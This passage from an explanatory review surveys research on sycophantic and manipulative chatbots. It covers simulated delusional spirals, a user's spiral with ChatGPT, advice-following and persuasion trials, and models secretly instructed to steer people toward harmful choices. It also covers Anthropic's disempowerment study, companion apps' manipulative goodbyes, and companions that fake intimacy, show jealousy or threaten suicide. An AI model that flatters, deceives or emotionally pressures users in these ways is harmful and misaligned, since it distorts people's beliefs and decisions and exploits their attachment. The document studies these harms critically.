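Real opinions don't move by a fixed percentage each week. A good appraisal or a job offer could outweigh months of small pushes, and if each push wore off before the next one, neither drift would build up. The calculations show only what would happen if the effects lasted and nothing else cancelled them out.

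### How a rational person can become certain of something false

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether only a careless person would become more confident without learning anything new. An ideal Bayesian revises their beliefs by exactly the amount that the evidence justifies, given their assumptions about where the evidence came from.

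Suppose vaccines are safe, and a user starts out 50% confident that they are. In each round of conversation, she says either that they are safe or that they aren't, choosing each opinion with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then finds two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. If it replies impartially, it reports one of the two at random. If it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making it up if necessary. She then updates her belief, assuming the reply was impartial.

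With these settings, each reply multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. A single reply against vaccines raises her confidence from 50% to 60%. She is then more likely to voice that opinion in the next round, which gives the chatbot another chance to confirm it. Once she has heard 12 more replies against vaccines than for them, her confidence passes 99%, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

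Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion a user happened to voice first, so half of the users became convinced of the falsehood and half of the truth. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, users became convinced of the falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made things up at random, without trying to please the user, did less harm than a sycophantic one.

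Preventing the chatbot from lying helped, but when it could report only true evidence, it still misled some users by choosing the truths that suited them. A companion could do the same by mentioning the claims handler's bad Mondays and never the good weeks.

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a full understanding of the chatbot's strategy, except for how often the chatbot used it. She had to estimate that from its replies while trying to answer her original question. Informed users reached false certainty much less often, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still reached it more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, the flattery was so obvious that they learned to discount it. When the chatbot was also restricted to true statements, false certainty still became more common as sycophancy increased. The truthful chatbot misled informed users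 more often than the one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to spot than inventions.

The title's phrase "ideal Bayesians" needs some care, because the uninformed user calculates perfectly but wrongly trusts her source. It isn't surprising that she can go badly wrong. Bayesian updating limits the risk for the informed user. If she starts at 50% confidence and her picture of the chatbot is correct, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The danger to each informed user is therefore small, but it could still affect many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

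The simulation also covers only one yes-or-no question and gives the user only one source. A real person can ask a doctor or a friend, and may start with much stronger beliefs. But real people are also less careful than ideal Bayesians and may want the flattering answer to be true.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar mechanism on people. They asked 557 participants to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with help from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then saw another sequence.

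When the new sequences were random examples of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points between the first and last rounds. When GPT-5.1 responded as it normally does, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. A chatbot instructed to confirm the participant's guess produced similar results.

The task took about five minutes and had little at stake. Participants who saw random sequences were also more likely to drop out before the final confidence rating, which may have affected the comparison of confidence. Still, the experiment supports the idea that examples chosen to fit a person's guess can increase their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

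### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a chatbot encourages a user over a long series of exchanges, and the user becomes dangerously confident in a false and often bizarre belief. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from near Toronto, is one of the best-reported cases. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, he had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT, about 14 hours a day. He came to believe he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. The conversation ran to more than a million words (Nolan, 2025).

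Futurism reports that Brooks questioned what he was hearing and asked for honest feedback more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy". According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), he is now suing OpenAI.

Asking again did not give Brooks an independent opinion, because the chatbot judging his belief had also encouraged it. Chandra and colleagues note that he eventually suspected sycophancy but continued to spiral, which is consistent with their finding that awareness offers incomplete protection. His case doesn't show that he reasoned like their ideal user, and talking to the chatbot for 14 hours a day may have affected him in ways that their model leaves out.

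*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers used a language model to help classify the 391,562 messages. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. For example, one idea was described as likely to become "multibillion-dollar IP".

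Moore and colleagues found some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but they counted summaries that reflect the user's statements back, which can be reasonable. The model they used to label messages agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Among the conversations whose chatbot model was known, most used GPT-4o. The researchers looked for people who had been harmed, so the figures describe what happens in spirals and can't be used to estimate how common spirals are.

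A chatbot might only go along with the delusions users bring to it, or it might also strengthen them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compared these possibilities using real chat logs and found that a statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the messages significantly better than one in which chatbots did not influence users. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, although a better fit to past conversations is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. The problem also seems to have outlasted the chatbots in the early cases. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests chatbots using transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, found that contemporary systems still show the behaviour typical of those spirals.

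Most drift will be harder to notice than this. The claims handler's belief that she should leave her job is reasonable, and it could become much stronger without anyone noticing anything odd. Her case is also harder to judge than Brooks's, because no proof or experiment could show whether she ought to leave.

### Which changes are legitimate

Any advice or friendship can change what people want. A friend might persuade the claims handler that her job is worth keeping, a teacher can give someone a lasting love of chemistry, and people often go to therapy because they want to change. A companion that says anything interesting will sometimes change people's preferences too.

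Carroll and colleagues point out that the same equations can describe a harmful influence or a welcome one, depending on the situation they represent. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone which changes are good. Suppose the assistant introduces Bob to opera, which he dislikes at first but comes to love, and the scores are the same as before. Most people would object much less, though some might still want the assistant to ask him first.

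*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far and how fast an assistant can move a person's preferences, measured by the distance between their expected preferences with the assistant and under a baseline. Suppose the claims handler's lean would have stayed at 0.55 without the companion. A cap of 0.02 a week would stop the first invented drift, which begins with a jump of 0.045. It would allow the second, which never moves her by more than 0.017 in a week, so catching that one would require a cap on the total change. But these caps apply equally to changes made for good and bad reasons. If she learned that her employer was about to close her office, she ought to change her mind quickly.

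Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, which allows an influence only if every version of the person would consider the assistant's policy at least as good as having no assistant. Telling the claims handler about her notice period would probably pass, because she would want to know whether she leaned towards leaving or staying. Talking her into resigning would not pass. But when the versions of a person disagree strongly, the only acceptable policy may be to do nothing.

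Another possibility is to judge how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences and might ignore illegitimate ones, but that telling them apart requires understanding what caused the change. One plausible criterion is how far the person directed the process. A change is more plausibly the claims handler's own if she went looking for the information, could examine the reasons and was free to reject them. This criterion is also hard to apply in some cases, such as when she tells the companion to hold her resignation letter and later orders it to send the letter, because both decisions are hers.

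People can also have preferences about how their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should represent these explicitly. In January, the claims handler might say that she would welcome new facts about money or other jobs, but does not want the companion to wear her down by repeating itself. Both invented drifts would break that rule, even though she approves of the results. The rule would also apply to advice that turned out well. That seems right, because a good outcome does not show that the companion respected her judgement.

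After a year of comforting repetition, she might change her rule too and say she wants repetition. Her January instructions should not bind her forever, but a dated log like the one in Gwern's design would let her compare them with what she wants now.

A friend who repeated the same opinion every week could cause the same drift, and might deserve the same criticism. But the claims handler knows a friend well enough to guess why he wants her to stay, while she is less likely to recognise a slight bias in a companion.

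## Whether people act on what the assistant tells them

A companion that shifts someone's outlook a little every week does less harm if the person never acts on the new outlook. In experiments, many people say they follow an assistant's advice, but the size of the effect depends on the kind of decision and on what researchers compared the assistant with.

### Three weeks after a conversation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has studied whether people follow a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Most chose a health, career or relationship problem, answered 16 questions about it, and discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions, for example by giving it the person's answers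 or withholding them. A control group talked to it about hobbies instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

Among participants who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received plenty of suggestions about hobbies. These figures don't measure how much the chatbot changed what people did. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how many would have done the same things anyway. Someone told to update their CV, for example, might have been about to do it already.

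The researchers also relied on participants' own reports. Participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A "yes" might have meant anything from a small first step to a complete change of course.

People followed serious advice about as often as trivial advice. A language model rated how consequential each recommendation was, how hard to reverse, and how long it would take. More than 60% of people reported following the advice with the highest ratings. Those with very severe problems were the least likely to follow it, but 62% of them still did. People followed career advice less often (64.8%) than health advice (73.0%).

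Giving the chatbot personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8 percentage points. The chatbot had only questionnaire answers, so Luettgau and colleagues suggest that a product that remembers hundreds of conversations might have a larger effect, but they did not test one.

Overall sycophancy was not clearly related to whether people followed advice. When the researchers split sycophancy into parts, they found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, or with more replies that seemed designed to win their approval. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, so they were not just acting on what they wanted to hear. These are correlations, and people who draw flattery out of a chatbot may differ in other ways from those who don't.

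Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Personalised advice led to slightly better well-being at follow-up than advice without personal information, but no better than talking about hobbies. Roughly 6–8% of people in each condition crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety between the two sessions, so discussing problems did not appear to make this more common.

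The advice in the trial was mostly sound. A separate model checked each reply before the participant saw it and flagged some as harmful. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, and that 22 people would have seen at least one without the filter. The trial therefore suggests that people readily follow reasonable advice from a chatbot, but it does not show how many would follow bad advice.

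### Decisions about money

Experiments that observe people's decisions have found less influence than studies that ask about them later. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. With 572 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

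*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a similar result for 400 people choosing a pension portfolio. Participants who started far from the recommended portfolio generally stayed far from it. About 0.93 of each extra unit of initial distance remained after they saw the recommendation. Adding an explanation written by a GPT model made no clear difference.

People deciding how much to give away usually know how generous they want to be, so advice adds little. But participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study brought a problem they wanted help with, and many probably needed an idea for what to do next. An assistant may therefore have more influence over how people pursue their aims than over the aims themselves. This would be somewhat reassuring for the claims handler, but she is asking her companion about both her aims and how to pursue them.

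### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Advice about conflicts is a harder case, because the assistant hears only one side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. This is best read as a gap in percentage points, because the human rate was zero in one of the comparisons, which used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with those writers 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

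The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined being at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. The supportive version endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

| Measure | Imagined disputes | Real past conflict |
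|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, supportive against critical AI | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, but a single conversation still raised their belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had seen critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted some fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen supportive ones. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

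People rated the supportive AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Telling them whether a reply came from an AI or a person did not change the reply's effect on their judgement, although they trusted the supposed human more. A friendly tone had no clear effect on their judgement. This is compatible with the earlier finding that training a model to be warm makes it less accurate, because Cheng and colleagues changed the tone but kept the verdict the same. A product that sounded more neutral but still took the user's side would probably do as much harm.

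The experiments lacked a neutral AI for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical AI making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The researchers measured intentions and letters, but not whether anyone made up with the other person. If the claims handler snapped at a colleague, an evening with a supportive companion might make her less inclined to apologise, but she could still change her mind when she saw the colleague the next morning.

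### AI advice compared with no advice

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that decided without an assistant, which is needed to test whether an ordinary sycophantic assistant leaves people worse off than no assistant. The 1,510 participants, all US adults, each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as sharing money with a stranger, dividing savings between a bank account and shares, working out a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

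Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision either alone, after a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary GPT model, or after a chat with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. If sycophancy makes people more extreme, those who leaned in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to the AI.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning, but it still brought people's choices closer together. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, roughly a fifth. People also made smaller errors on questions with a right answer. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, while the gap widened with marginal significance in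 only one, about the price of coffee. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the AI to push people apart.

In the more sycophantic version of the chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the narrowing almost disappeared. But even this version did not push people significantly further apart than they would have been without it.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the AI despite its slant. The AI still raised some opposing points and useful facts, and choices converged more when it raised more of them. People who know that chatbots flatter may also discount the flattery, as the informed users did in the simulation of delusional spirals. This would explain why choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among occasional users. The evidence for these explanations is mostly correlational.

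Convergence is good when a question has a right answer, but most of the tasks did not have one. Suppose two claims handlers hate their jobs, and one leans towards leaving because she has savings, but the other towards staying because she has none. An adviser who brought their decisions closer might serve both of them badly. On subjective questions, people became more confident that they had chosen well, but a persuasive adviser can raise confidence without improving the choice.

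Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that competition would make assistants more sycophantic. They sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favoured the user's leaning on average, but this tendency had not increased since 2024. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These results are evidence against competition making assistants more sycophantic, but they come from short exchanges without any memory of the user. In several of the tests described earlier, a memory profile increased agreement considerably.

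These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, because the two teams made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that criticised the user, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an AI with no AI. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared two levels of sycophancy, they also found that the more sycophantic chatbot left people closer to where they started. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer support to criticism, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who already get plenty of agreement don't want more. Both findings can be true if people prefer a generous but limited amount of agreement.

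The kind of question probably matters too. A model can help a lot with a decision about tax, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account to work from. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more damage in conflicts and matters of identity. The claims handler's decision involves both kinds of question. A companion can help her calculate how long her savings would last, but it can't find out for itself whether her manager is a bully.

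### Open persuasion and hidden aims

The assistants in these studies were not trying to persuade users of a particular view, but other researchers have instructed models to do so. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. The models argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

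Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later, so a single conversation can have some lasting influence.

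Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. The models received details such as the participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it, their age and their party. This is evidence against the fear that an assistant becomes far more persuasive once it knows which appeals work on someone. The increase of about four points in Luettgau and colleagues' trial is not directly comparable, because it was an increase in the share of people who followed advice. Knowing someone's circumstances can make advice more practical without making an argument more convincing. But neither team tested an assistant that had been hearing about someone's troubles for months.

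*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that more closely resembles the use of a companion. People used a chatbot for eight weeks while it subtly tried to influence their politics, and their views hardly changed. They were more likely than the comparison group to notice its attempts to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much as other users did.

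This result suggests that small pushes do not necessarily add up, as they do in the invented example where a companion moves someone 3% of the way towards a conclusion each week. The researchers describe their intervention as restrained, though, and most people hear about politics from many other sources. Someone who discusses a decision mainly with one companion would have less to counteract its influence.

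People appear easier to steer when they have not yet made up their minds. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants imaginary problems with one good option and three harmful ones. Some problems involved purchases. Others involved emotional difficulties, such as a conflict, and their harmful options included withdrawing or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI and rated them again. One AI tried to help, while two others had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option.

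In the emotional problems, 42.3% of cases shifted towards a harmful option after a talk with the AI that had only the hidden aim, compared with 12.8% after a talk with the helpful one. In the financial problems, about 61% shifted with the hidden aim. The figure for the helpful AI was much lower, though the paper gives it as 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results section. Giving the second manipulative AI a list of psychological tactics made little difference to how many people it swayed, so a company or a criminal would not need much expertise to get a similar result.

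Most people did not seem to realise that the AI had a hidden aim. In the emotional problems, 86.4% found it helpful, compared with 87.1% for the helpful AI. Only 8.1% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive, although the researchers had not asked about one. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites later research in which AIs with hidden incentives also shifted people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations.

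Sabour and colleagues used imaginary problems, so participants could change their minds without consequences. That probably made them easier to sway than someone about to give up a salary. The experiment shows what an assistant can do when its operator wants to mislead people, but not how many operators want to.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments use assigned problems and short conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that ordinary customers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. Transcripts rarely show what a user's values are, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

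They divide this potential into three kinds, and the claims handler could experience all three. In reality distortion, the companion might confirm that her manager is plotting to get rid of her, with only her account as evidence. In value judgement distortion, it might decide for her that loyalty to an employer is foolish, and she might adopt that view without asking herself whether she agrees. In action distortion, it might write her resignation letter and tell her when to send it, and she might follow its instructions even though the letter did not express what she wanted.

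Claude models sorted the conversations so that no researcher had to read customers' private messages. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and another graded the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its grades on a test set were within one level of a human's. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
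|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, there would still be about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion. The topic makes a large difference. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was close to zero for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations, and under 1% for education and careers, which presumably includes many conversations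 about homework and job applications. The claims handler's conversations about her husband and her unhappiness might therefore carry more risk than her questions about CVs.

In cases of reality distortion, Claude most often validated what the user already believed, and much less often invented information. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. In cases of value judgement distortion, Claude typically judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner toxic. In cases of action distortion, it usually wrote a complete script, often for a message to a partner or relative.

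Users usually asked for these answers, with questions like "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the reply. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement, with Claude going along, rather than being passively manipulated. This fits the transcripts, but Anthropic is still responsible because it decides how Claude responds when someone asks to be told what to do. Asking for a script isn't always a sign of a problem, either. Someone who struggles to write a difficult message may know exactly what they want to express, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues accept that deferring to another's judgement is not disempowering in itself.

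The researchers also tracked four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely, though they are not disempowering in themselves. They found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in about 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and severe deference to the AI as an authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential generally became more common as these factors became more severe.

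### Regret, approval and the rise over time

Some users returned to the same conversation to say what had happened next. The researchers found signs that people had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In a group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it at once. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." Most people who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and some had already ended relationships or lost money as a result.

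Users can rate Claude conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or accepted value judgements that were not their own, but above average when people had adopted false beliefs. A company can therefore learn from users' regret that a message went badly, but not that a user still holds a false belief.

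These ratings could affect later models if a company trained on them, as with the GPT-4o update. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a preference model trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations likely to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among its picks barely changed as the sets grew, which suggests that the preference model scored both kinds about the same. On these prompts, training with this preference model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not solve it.

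Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sensitive topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't explain all of the increase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharp increase, but the overall rise was gradual, and the researchers can't say whether the new models contributed. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of customers may have started leaving ratings. Better models also give people fewer technical failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

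### What a single transcript leaves out

Most consequences of a conversation come after it ends, so a transcript doesn't show them. If the claims handler sent the resignation letter and regretted it in September, she might never tell Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues therefore say their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a minimum. A transcript also can't show what she would have done without the companion, so researchers need a comparison group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses one in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It counts a model's manipulative cues separately from any change in people's beliefs or behaviour, and compares that change with the change in people who only read information cards.

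The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person across conversations. This matters for companions because a reviewer might correctly grade each of the claims handler's eighty conversations as "none" or "mild" and still miss a slant that shows only across all of them. The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If severe reality distortion occurred at random, someone with eighty conversations would have about a 6% chance of encountering it at least once. It is probably concentrated among a smaller number of people who encounter it repeatedly, but the study can't show how many people that is.

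### How these results can all be true

An assistant can improve the average decision and still do serious harm to a few people. At the rate found for Claude, about eight of the roughly 10,000 conversations Conlon and Schwardmann recorded would have involved severe reality distortion, too few to affect an average. The real number was probably lower, because choices like how to divide three dollars with a stranger are unlikely to affect anyone's sense of reality. The Claude study measured signs of harm and did not count the people who left a conversation with a more accurate view of their situation.

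People's willingness to act also varies with what the assistant offers. They often report following practical suggestions for problems they raised. They seem much harder to persuade on questions they have already settled, such as their politics or how much to give to charity. Agreement does little to change what someone intends to do, but it can remove a reason to reconsider, as when a supportive reply makes a person less likely to apologise.

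The balance may change over a long relationship. In January, the companion could tell the claims handler many things she didn't know, about notice periods, savings and other employers. By the eightieth conversation it would have few new facts to offer, but it could still agree with her. If the benefit Conlon and Schwardmann found comes from information, it should shrink over the months, while the effect Cheng and colleagues found might not. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments discussed the same personal decision with an assistant for months.

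## How companion apps hold on to their users

The claims handler might open the app less often once her companion has few new facts to offer. That would be fine for her but bad for a company that earns money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases. Researchers have recorded what companion apps write to people at such moments.

### Saying goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, as they would to a person, which gives the app a last chance to persuade them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations on three chat systems, and in over half of some of the longest ones.

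The researchers tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o chat casually with each one for four exchanges, then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app and judged whether each was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish; with it, the average is 31%. The researchers scripted the user's side, so only the apps' replies were real, although the abstract describes these as "real farewells".

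The table shows how often each tactic appeared in the manipulative replies, followed by the results of two experiments with people. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used several tactics.

| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Messages people then sent | Seconds they stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
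| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built. They then had to say goodbye, and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five manipulative tactics kept people longer, and the most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

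The study's claim that manipulation raises engagement "by up to 14×" comes from that reply. The ratio is large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. The difference in time was about 82 seconds. If all eighty of the claims handler's conversations ended this way, and the manipulation kept its full effect, she would spend less than two extra hours in total.

Hints of something more to come kept people talking by making them curious. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, probably because they were sending short retorts. Many people also replied politely. When the companion described grabbing one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back after eight that evening. In about three quarters of the 250 conversations where people wrote back after a manipulative reply, they said again that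 they were leaving.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Neither length shows what happens after months of use. Guilt played no measurable part in these short conversations, but De Freitas and colleagues think it might in a closer relationship.

To measure the harm to companies, the researchers showed 1,137 people a farewell from an invented app and asked how strongly they intended to stop using it. Neediness and physical restraint raised that intention sharply. The hint did not, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company testing all these replies would therefore find that the one best at keeping people also provoked the least resentment. However, the participants had no attachment to the invented app, so their answers may not predict what real customers would do.

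### Sixteen romantic relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Six of the 16 had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and the rest had used companion apps. The researchers sorted the companions' behaviour into three groups: manufacturing intimacy, fostering co-dependency and violating boundaries.

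Manufacturing intimacy means making the relationship feel closer or more real, often before the user has asked. One woman's AI wrote an essay on a subject they had discussed and ended it by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and she said yes. Other companions proposed marriage, claimed to exist in the real world or brought home imaginary gifts.

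A companion fosters co-dependency when it presents itself as needing the user, or as meeting needs that nobody else can. After one woman said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, the companion repeatedly asked whether she really did. It also sent her unprompted messages. She recognised that these might be the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she came to feel that the companion needed her company because it existed only while they were talking.

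Some companions claimed to understand the user better than anyone else. When one woman's parents disapproved of her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people did not understand her. Comfort like this can be kind, and the companion may have been right about her parents. But it becomes more harmful if it makes her less likely to talk to them. The claims handler's companion could do something similar by telling her that her husband cares more about the mortgage than about her.

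Boundary violations included insults, jealousy and unwanted sexual talk. One woman was visiting her boyfriend in another city when her companion sent notifications to her phone, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" In the most extreme case, a companion threatened to kill himself when a woman tried to end the relationship.

Emotional pressure sometimes led users to pay. One woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments, and she used up her daily free messages trying to win him back, then had to pay to continue. Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's wish to build and look after relationships.

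A sample of 16 can show that a behaviour exists and how it feels to the people who experience it. It is also fairly likely to reveal common behaviours. If something happened to one user in ten, a random group of 16 would include at least one case about 81% of the time. But a sample this small can't show how common a behaviour is. One participant reported a suicide threat, and even in a random sample that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 30%.

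This sample wasn't random either. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people because they had posted publicly about their relationships. Participants chose which excerpts to share, and three shared none, including the woman who described the jealous notifications. The study had no comparison group, so the interviews can't show whether the companions left people worse off. The next section covers studies of loneliness and dependence that offer more evidence on this.

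### Benchmarks for attachment

Researchers can't interview people about every new model, so several teams have built benchmarks that measure whether a model encourages attachment. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) contains 368 test messages based on themes from 53 Reddit posts about emotionally important relationships with AI. In one message, the user tells the AI that it is the only one who truly understands them.

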